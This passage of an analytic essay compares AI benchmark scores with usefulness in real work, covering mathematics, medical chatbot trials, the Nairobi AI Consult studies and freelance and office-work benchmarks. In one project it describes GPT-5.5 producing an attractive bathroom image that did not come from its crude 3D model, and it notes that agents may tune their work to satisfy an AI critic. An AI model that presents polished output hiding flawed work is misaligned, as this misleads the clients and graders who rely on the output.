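Mathematicians also do more than solve stated problems. Twenty-five Fields Medalists signed a declaration in September 2026, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but describe solving them as "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding".

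They argue that the proxy used to work because people almost always needed new ideas to solve a famous problem, and other mathematicians then studied and simplified those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems no longer tracks what the field understands. In psychological testing terms, the proxy loses construct validity because the way people get the score has changed.

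The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates the concern. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof with a four-page note and no paper. The hypothesis is proved, but most of the work of explaining why it is true still had to be done.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that standards of understanding have always changed. He notes that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and that an AI's proof may also take many people to interpret. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a proof must be easy to follow, but the medallists' concern remains because people still have to interpret the proof, and a benchmark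 that counts solved problems leaves out that work.

The size of the gap in mathematics depends on what we mean by usefulness. A checked proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but it may be only a start for someone who wants to understand why it's true or use the method elsewhere.

### Whether format or training explains the success

Epoch AI calculates a version of its capability index for each subject. As its *Domain-specific ECI* explains, each version keeps the index's estimate of how hard each benchmark is, but rates a model only on the benchmarks in that subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

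This result shows that models can be stronger in one subject than another even when the tests have similar formats. It doesn't show that coding scores overstate usefulness, because both numbers come from benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have long had the opposite profile, with better results in software than in mathematics. Mathematics is therefore not the easiest subject for every model, and developers' training choices probably matter. High scores on the general index don't guarantee good office work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the models tried on Epoch AI's own tasks met its standard for employees.

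Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, attributes Astra's success in mathematics to training. Developers can generate as many mathematical facts as they like and check them with a program, which they can't do for a military strategy. Wei claims that tasks are as easy to train on as they are to verify, which also implies that AI should do better at mathematics than at military strategy.

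Under the format explanation, a mathematics score is more accurate because the test resembles the work, while under the training explanation, models really are better at mathematics because they have had more useful practice. Both can be true, and both predict high scores together with real discoveries.

Public knowledge could be a third factor. Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems without web search. Many of those problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so it had evidently memorised much of the literature. Mathematicians also publish most of what a solver needs to know. A model can't have learned a company's private code or unwritten rules in the same way.

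The comparison therefore supports the claim that a benchmark is a better guide to real work when the work comes as an exact question with a checkable answer. It doesn't show how much of the gap between benchmarks and real work in other fields is due to format, because mathematics also differs from office work and most programming in its training data and available context. The experiments that rewrote coding tasks with less information are better evidence of the effect of format.

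## Medical questions answered by a model alone and used by people

Most benchmarks leave out the person who has to describe a problem and act on the answer. In a randomized study led by the University of Oxford, language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of medical cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that mostly used search engines. In Nairobi, clinicians made fewer errors when one of these models checked their notes, but a later trial found no clear benefit to patients' health.

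### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues released the study in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026. It had 1,298 participants, all based in the UK, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes the participants' task as deciding whether and how to seek care, and naming any conditions that might explain the symptoms.

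The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other method they liked, and also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
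| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | Just over 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% | Models gave no advantage over these methods |

The models alone failed to name a relevant condition in only 5% of cases, but the failure rate was 60 percentage points higher when people used them. For the choice of action, the models alone were wrong in almost 44% of cases, and the error rate was about 12 points higher when people used them. So even a perfect conversation would often have ended in bad advice about what to do next. This advice matters more to a patient than the diagnosis, because someone who gets to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of their condition.

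The participants worked from written scenarios and had no symptoms of their own. A real patient has a stronger reason to keep asking questions and can check for a symptom that the chatbot mentions, but doesn't start with a doctor's written summary. The study could overstate or understate the gap for people who are ill.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood floods the space around the brain. Science News compares two participants' conversations with GPT-4o about it. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised them to seek medical help immediately. The second wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room,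 advice that could have killed a real patient.

The second description leaves out that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked about this, but the participant had no reason to know that it was the most important detail. The model was also partly at fault, since a stiff neck with a severe headache is a warning sign even without a sudden onset.

Users can also miss useful information in the model's reply. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Thirty conversations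 are too few to show how much each of these failures contributes to the gap.

People also leave out information when they ask about their own health. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed a large collection of real health conversations with chatbots and found that users may unintentionally omit context, which can lead to misleading replies. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the orderly case a benchmark supplies. Whoever wrote the case has already done part of the diagnostic work by deciding which facts belong in it.

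### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also compared their result with the models' scores on standard medical questions and with conversations in which a language model played the patient. Neither predicted the problems that real people had.

A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and can describe it clearly, so it may leave out less than a person would. The same limitation applies to the coding experiments in which simulated users answered questions or revealed requirements gradually. Those experiments are good evidence that incomplete instructions hurt performance, but the size of the effect could be quite different with real users.

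The answer format can also change a medical score, even when nobody plays the patient. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people on how urgently they need care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Their test required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use, because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context.

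In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the study's 60 basic cases to six newer models, but not to ChatGPT Health. They rewrote each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts.

| Wording | Form of answer | Correct on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
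| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The free-text answers look much more dangerous, but the last column covers only four cases. Every free-text answer scored as too low recommended same-day care, which the scale treats as "within 24–48 hours" rather than as an emergency. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. A single-message test can't show what would happen after the patient checked.

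In a separate experiment on an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct multiple-choice answer in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A multiple-choice test can therefore make one model look far worse than another when both would give a patient the same advice.

These results support part of OpenAI's objection, because the format strongly affected the measured error. But natural wording did not make the models more accurate overall when they answered in free text. The rewritten messages also kept every medical fact, so they don't test what happens when a patient leaves one out.

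### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credited the tool and said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

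The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda checked 100 of its responses, found none unsafe, and rated 85 of them four or five out of five. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda rebuilt it in January 2025 to check the notes automatically whenever a clinician finished an important section. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means optional advice, and a red warning stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Penda had considered waiting to check the notes until the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

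*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the new version of the tool. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits for each error avoided |
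|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests and investigations | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The new design wasn't enough by itself. In the first month, clinicians with the tool ended visits with a red warning unresolved only slightly less often than those in the comparison group, where the software recorded the warnings but did not show them. Penda then had experienced users coach their colleagues, discussed cases in which the tool had helped, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. It also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because advice was of little use if it arrived after the patient had collected their medicine.

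Clinicians resolved more warnings after this, and the tool had a larger effect on errors. Coaching is a plausible cause, but Penda had also cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the warnings during the first month. Clinicians had also become more used to the tool, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians saw only the written record, so more thorough notes could have improved the ratings even if the care was the same. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the visits, it found a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians did, 22% compared with 13%.

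### The effect on patients

A second trial measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

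After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

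Expert reviewers did find better work in the AI group. The odds of their rating a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high, and the result for diagnoses was similar. This agrees with the earlier study, but higher-rated care may not make patients much healthier. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI, yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Most patients evidently recover, or at least avoid serious problems for two weeks, despite imperfect care.

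Clinicians also did not follow much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so stronger encouragement might have produced a larger effect, but the trial did not test this. There were also so few treatment failures that there was little room for a visible improvement.

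### Whether better questions close the gap

A chatbot can ask for the details it needs when people don't know which ones matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary AI system with one designed to seek context, using participants' own health questions. The context-seeking system asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies, while the ordinary one did so in 8.0%, and participants preferred the context-seeking system. This shows that people will accept clarifying questions, but not that they get better advice as a result.

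Google's AMIE takes this approach further by leading the whole conversation. It asks about symptoms, keeps track of possible diagnoses and missing information, and summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

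In earlier tests with actors as patients, AMIE had matched or beaten primary care doctors at diagnosis. The simulated consultations therefore predicted its diagnostic performance fairly well. One possible reason is that AMIE does more to draw out the relevant information, so less depends on how well the patient describes the problem.

The 90% can't be compared directly with the 34.5% in the Oxford study, because AMIE got credit for a diagnosis anywhere on its list, while the Oxford score counts what the participants concluded. The clinicians also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. All the patients in the AMIE study spoke English as their main language, could use a computer and had only one main complaint, and the clinic had already ruled out emergencies. There was no control group, and a physician watched every conversation. The study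 is good evidence that an AI system can collect useful information from real patients, but it doesn't show that patients would make the right decision without a clinician.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) reports that patients in a study by Cotte and colleagues were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. This is encouraging for purpose-built tools, but people may use a general chatbot quite differently.

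### Limits of the model, the interface and people's training

Both the Oxford study and the Nairobi studies used GPT-4o, so a difference in models can't explain why it helped clinicians but not the public. The clinicians had examined the patient and written notes before the model gave any advice, and they had the training to judge its suggestions. The studies also measured different outcomes, so it's impossible to say how much each advantage contributed.

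Some of the Oxford failures come from the model, which can recommend the wrong action even when given the full scenario. A more capable model could make fewer of these mistakes and could also recognise danger in a vague description. But a newer model doesn't necessarily need medical training to ask good questions. AMIE uses Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning, and its developers guided the conversation through prompts and software.

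A stronger model can be less useful if it doesn't suit the setting. Penda found that quick replies mattered more than the extra reasoning ability of slower models, because clinicians needed the advice before they moved on. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would rank the slower models higher.

Penda could coach its clinicians to write notes earlier and pay attention to warnings, and METR's developers might have gained from more practice with their tools. A member of the public with a sudden headache gets no such training, so a chatbot for the public has to work for people who don't know what to tell it.

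## Freelance projects and office tasks compared with professional work

Some benchmarks now use jobs that people have done for pay, or close imitations of them, and compare the AI's work with a professional's. Scores on these benchmarks started low but have risen quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% in October 2025 and about 16% in July 2026. These benchmarks are good evidence that agents working alone often fall short of what a client would accept, but weak evidence about the effect of format, because they also differ in subject matter and in the software available to the agent.

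### The projects in the Remote Labor Index

In the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets a client's brief and has to deliver the finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built the benchmark (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They hired 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They discarded most of the 550 projects they collected this way, for example because a project was incomplete or needed contact with the client, and added a few dozen from other sources.

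Each project has a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recording of the voiceover as the only input file. Another is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours, according to Brand and Burnham. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

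The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical jobs, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. They also excluded anything that required talking to the client or working in a team. The lack of client contact makes the benchmark easier than real freelancing, but it also omits back-end programming, which agents do well, so the score is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do.

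### What counts as success

Three people judge each deliverable separately, and the majority decides. An agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did. Mazeika and colleagues define the automation rate as the share of projects that meet this standard. They had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked judges to assess each deliverable as a whole. This takes 11 minutes on average.

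The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked every deliverable that the judges had passed, which could catch undeserved passes but not undeserved failures.

The standard is also strict, because the agent has to match one particular professional's finished work. A second freelancer with the same brief and no chance to ask questions would probably fail some of the time, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that projects had already merged. If freelancers also passed 68% of the time, an agent's score of 15.8% would be about 23% of theirs, which is still low.

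Most of the early failures fell far short of acceptable work. Manus, a commercial product, had the highest automation rate of the first six agents, at 2.5%. GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. Unwritten requirements can't explain failures like these. However, newer models generally did better when judges compared the agents with one another, so there was some progress that the automation rate was too strict to show.

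### From 2.5% to about 16%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models beat the previous record of 4.17%, set by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) and other press reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that people had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% is about 38 successes out of 240, so it probably includes those projects.

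Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also ranked Fable 5 first in July 2026, at 15.8%. That ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and other autumn models, so the best agents may now do considerably better. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, Fable 5's margin of error is about 5 points either way. The rise since October 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

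The rise came from better models and from improvements the researchers made to the agents' setup. The first agents had an hour for each project, a budget of at most $30, and a computer with little of the relevant software. The newer ones have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where a task needs it, a powerful graphics processor. They work in Claude Code or Codex, with an extra tool for operating graphical programs. A second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the reviewer approves it or the budget runs out.

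Nobody has published results for an older model in this set-up, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. More time and software alone don't seem to have been enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only 3.75%. The model clearly mattered too, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5's tokens cost more, and the researchers set both limits so that most projects would finish within them.

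The benchmark may still understate what agents can do. Brand and Burnham point out that programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents have to use less capable alternatives. A freelancer would normally choose their own software.

### A model judge calibrated on older agents

Paying people to judge every deliverable is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could do it. This judge opened the AI's files and the professional's in the relevant applications and assessed whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its acceptance threshold until it passed about as many deliverables from four older agents as human judges had. They then used the same threshold to evaluate two newer models.

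| Agents | Pass rate from human judges | Pass rate from the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The researchers chose the threshold to produce the match in the first row, so the match is not evidence of accuracy. A judge that passed 3.3% of deliverables at random would have matched too. For GPT-5.5, people must have rejected at least 65% of the deliverables that the model judge passed.

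In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a home, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and use software to produce the images from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator, rather than the model, to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the room's geometry to notice that the picture didn't come from it.

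The Center for AI Safety argues that an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI workers it grades, since both struggle to operate professional software. This is convincing, and it may also explain why the judge became less accurate with newer models. Any judge can reject a corrupt file or an eight-second video, but as those failures become rarer, a larger share of the faults are ones that only a competent user of the software would find.

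The critic, which the older agents lacked, may have made the problem worse. If the newer agents revised their work until another AI approved of it, they would tend to remove only the faults that an AI can detect. The researchers did not test this by comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the critic.

The model judge did rank the agents much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order), although only a handful of agents were ranked. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but this doesn't extend to the size of the progress. Between the older agents and Opus 4.8, the pass rate rose by 5 points according to people and by almost 16 according to the model judge.

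This is the clearest measured case of a grading error that grows as models improve. The models are ranked nearly correctly, but their scores and the rate at which those scores improve are both wrong by a factor of two or three. It also shows that a benchmark built on real projects can still greatly overstate what agents can do if it uses the wrong grader.

### Success did not fall with project length

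METR's time horizons depend on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This assumption failed on the Remote Labor Index, where agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the freelancer.

The Center for AI Safety gives examples suggesting that the time a task takes a professional may not indicate how hard it is for an agent. Transcribing music or testing a real-time game can be quick for a professional, but current agents can't do either. Digital art and programming can take a person hours, while an agent finishes in minutes.

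The projects' long average of 29 hours is probably not the main reason scores are so low, because agents don't do much better on the short projects. Length could still have a modest effect, but it would be hard to detect. GPT-5.5 passed only about 15 projects in total, so each length group has very few successes, and the freelancers reported their own hours.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other benchmarks imitate office work. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and check it against World Health Organization standards. According to *ShellBench* (2026), experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is usually the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties.

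For Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on made-up client projects. They took roles such as partner and analyst, messaged each other, and produced spreadsheets and reports, while one of them played the client. The projects resulted in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that required an agent to use those files.

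In one task, the agent receives the details of a data breach and must decide whether the exposed information is personal data under European law. The files also cover an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU, so the agent has to work out what is relevant. Other tasks require a single number, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio, which may depend on several spreadsheets.

The table uses Brand and Burnham's comparison from February 2026.

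| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI | Freelancers had done them for pay |
| Files | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files | Only what the task needs |
| Usual output | Office documents | Short written answers | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Interaction after the prompt | None | None | None |
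| Grader | Experts | Model judge | Experts |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The model judge in APEX-Agents has an easier job than the one that failed on freelance projects, because it only checks answers against criteria that experts wrote, as in Mercor's APEX-1. Each task has about four criteria, all short true-or-false statements, and an agent has to meet every one. Vidgen and colleagues compared the judge with experts on 747 decisions about whether a criterion was met and found it was right 98.5% of the time.

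That shows that the judge applies the criteria correctly, but not that an answer that meets them would satisfy a client. Vidgen and colleagues also tested the judge only on models available at the time. The freelance project experiment is a good reason to repeat such a check whenever models improve, even though short factual criteria should be much harder to satisfy with a polished but faulty answer.

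Results on APEX-Agents also vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the original paper, passed 24.0% of tasks on an average attempt. It passed 36.7% at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% all eight times. The average score doesn't show this variation, which matters to a user who has a single answer and no list of criteria to check it against.

### Why these scores don't measure the effect of format

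GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are 70 points apart even though they share most of the features that usually count as format. Both supply only the necessary files, give a single prompt, allow no questions, let the agent search the web, and have experts compare its work with a professional's. So although the least cluttered office benchmark has the highest score and the one with real projects has the lowest, realism may not account for the difference.

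GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index is mostly visual and audio work, which they do badly. Only the Remote Labor Index uses real projects, so nobody can tell from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from using real projects and how much from multimedia. Separating the two effects would require testing real office jobs or invented multimedia jobs, scored by the same graders.

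APEX-Agents differs from the others in its cluttered folders, its use of a model as judge and its mix of occupations. The experts who wrote its tasks could also try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to be harder. Such revision lowers the score regardless of format, so 30% is not the share of ordinary banking or legal tasks that an agent can do.

Length doesn't explain the scores either, since GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long as those in APEX-Agents.

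The scaffolds differ too, and Brand and Burnham suspect that some of them lowered the models' scores. APEX-Agents gives models dozens of special tools for jobs such as editing a document's footer. Many of these tools are wrappers around standard programming libraries that models probably know better, so an ordinary coding agent might score higher. For GDPval, OpenAI tested its own models with web search and a programming tool, while Claude models ran in Anthropic's web app. On the original Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it used typed commands and 0.8% when it operated the screen, a difference of only two projects.

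Outdated tasks could also raise GDPval's scores. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of its public tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if those months were still to come, but an agent with web access can look up what happened.

These benchmarks can show whether agents are improving at each kind of work, but the differences between their scores can't show how many points an AI loses because of clutter, real clients or stricter grading.

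### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, is designed to combine real professional projects with automatic grading. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and most come from projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent has five hours and works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use.

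Like Terminal-Bench, the benchmark includes only tasks with a checkable result. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a task to rebuild an existing game, because a program can compare the new map and characters with the originals. The tasks are long and use real tools, but somebody has already decided what the result should be.

In June 2026, the best combination of model and agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks, although it scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

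By September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and listed its score as 59.3%. This score is not directly comparable with the 24.0% because it is an average that includes partial credit, while the 24.0% counts only tasks that the agent completed in full. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, gives both measures on its *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. The last column comes from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers a revised set of 122 tasks.

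| Model | Full passes, version 1 | Average with partial credit, version 1 | Full passes, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 47.9% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 43.4% |

Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that co-leads the benchmark, gives the same two version 1 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Full passes therefore rose from about a quarter in June to about a third with GPT-6 Astra in September. This gain of 8 to 10 points, rather than 35, is still rapid progress.

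GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 47.5% on version 1.1. Comparing this with the 24.0% from June would exaggerate the gain, because GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points higher on version 1.1 than on version 1. Within version 1.1, scores have still risen quickly, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither measure corresponds exactly to usefulness or accounts for how much time the work would save. An agent that gets most of a financial model right earns partial credit, but a person still has to find the mistake. A full pass is closer to work that a client could use immediately, but a result that needs only a two-minute correction gets no credit.

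The set-up affects scores here too. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% in Claude Code in the June paper. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, it passed 27.0% with the same scaffold, at roughly twice the total cost. Some of the June scores were probably too low, so part of the apparent progress since then may come from better test conditions.

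Subject matter also makes a large difference within this benchmark. Sun and colleagues report average scores of roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25% in education. Graders vary somewhat between tasks, and some fields have only a few tasks, but the wide spread supports the view that subject matter explains much of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

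Even the ranking of models depends on which real projects a benchmark uses. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, but on version 1 of Agents' Last Exam it scored 25.7%, just below GPT-5.5's 26.6%. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a less capable variant of Fable 5 during that test, which could explain part of the reversal. The two benchmarks' different tasks and graders are also plausible causes. A company that needs animations and one that needs financial models could reasonably choose different AIs.

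### Whether realistic tests stay hard

The recent rises weaken the argument that low scores on realistic benchmarks show AI does well on tests but can't do real work. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham thought the Remote Labor Index would take the longest of the three benchmarks to saturate. They may still be right, but its top score nearly quadrupled in the next five months.

A benchmark's realism doesn't determine its difficulty. GDPval's tasks imitate real jobs, yet by February the best model already matched or beat professionals on 74% of them. APEX-Agents is hard partly because its writers designed it to be. Early scores on the Remote Labor Index were low partly because agents had only an hour and poor tools. Low scores on a realistic test can therefore rise without the test becoming any more or less realistic.

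The rises also don't show that the problem of format has been solved. Sun and colleagues observe that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used, verifiable test, and they hope their benchmark will have this effect. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments. Such training can make a model more useful, but if Wei is right that easily checked tasks are the easiest to train on, scores could still rise faster than usefulness in jobs that involve consulting the client along the way.

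All four benchmarks leave that part out. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people on work their benchmark excludes. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said core tasks took up 47% of their time. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. If AI did all the core tasks instantly and nothing else changed, a week's work would still take 53% as long, a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

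Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it. Checking may take a while. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables that the Center for AI Safety shows as examples would pass as finished work. One, an engagement ring design, looks good at first, and a client might notice the crude prongs holding the stone only after looking closely at the 3D model.

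## AI tried on the everyday work of research organisations

An organisation that tries AI on its own work knows what it would accept, whereas the judges of freelance projects had to imagine what a client would accept. Three organisations that do AI research published evidence of this kind in October and November 2026. Epoch AI found that the best models met about two thirds of the criteria it applies to employees, but none of their work was good enough to use unchanged. OpenAI estimated that its agents finished almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. Google DeepMind reported that people were still involved in most code changes. These results are good evidence that models with very high benchmark scores often fail to produce finished work, but weaker evidence about how much work AI saves, because each organisation measured something different.

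### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work

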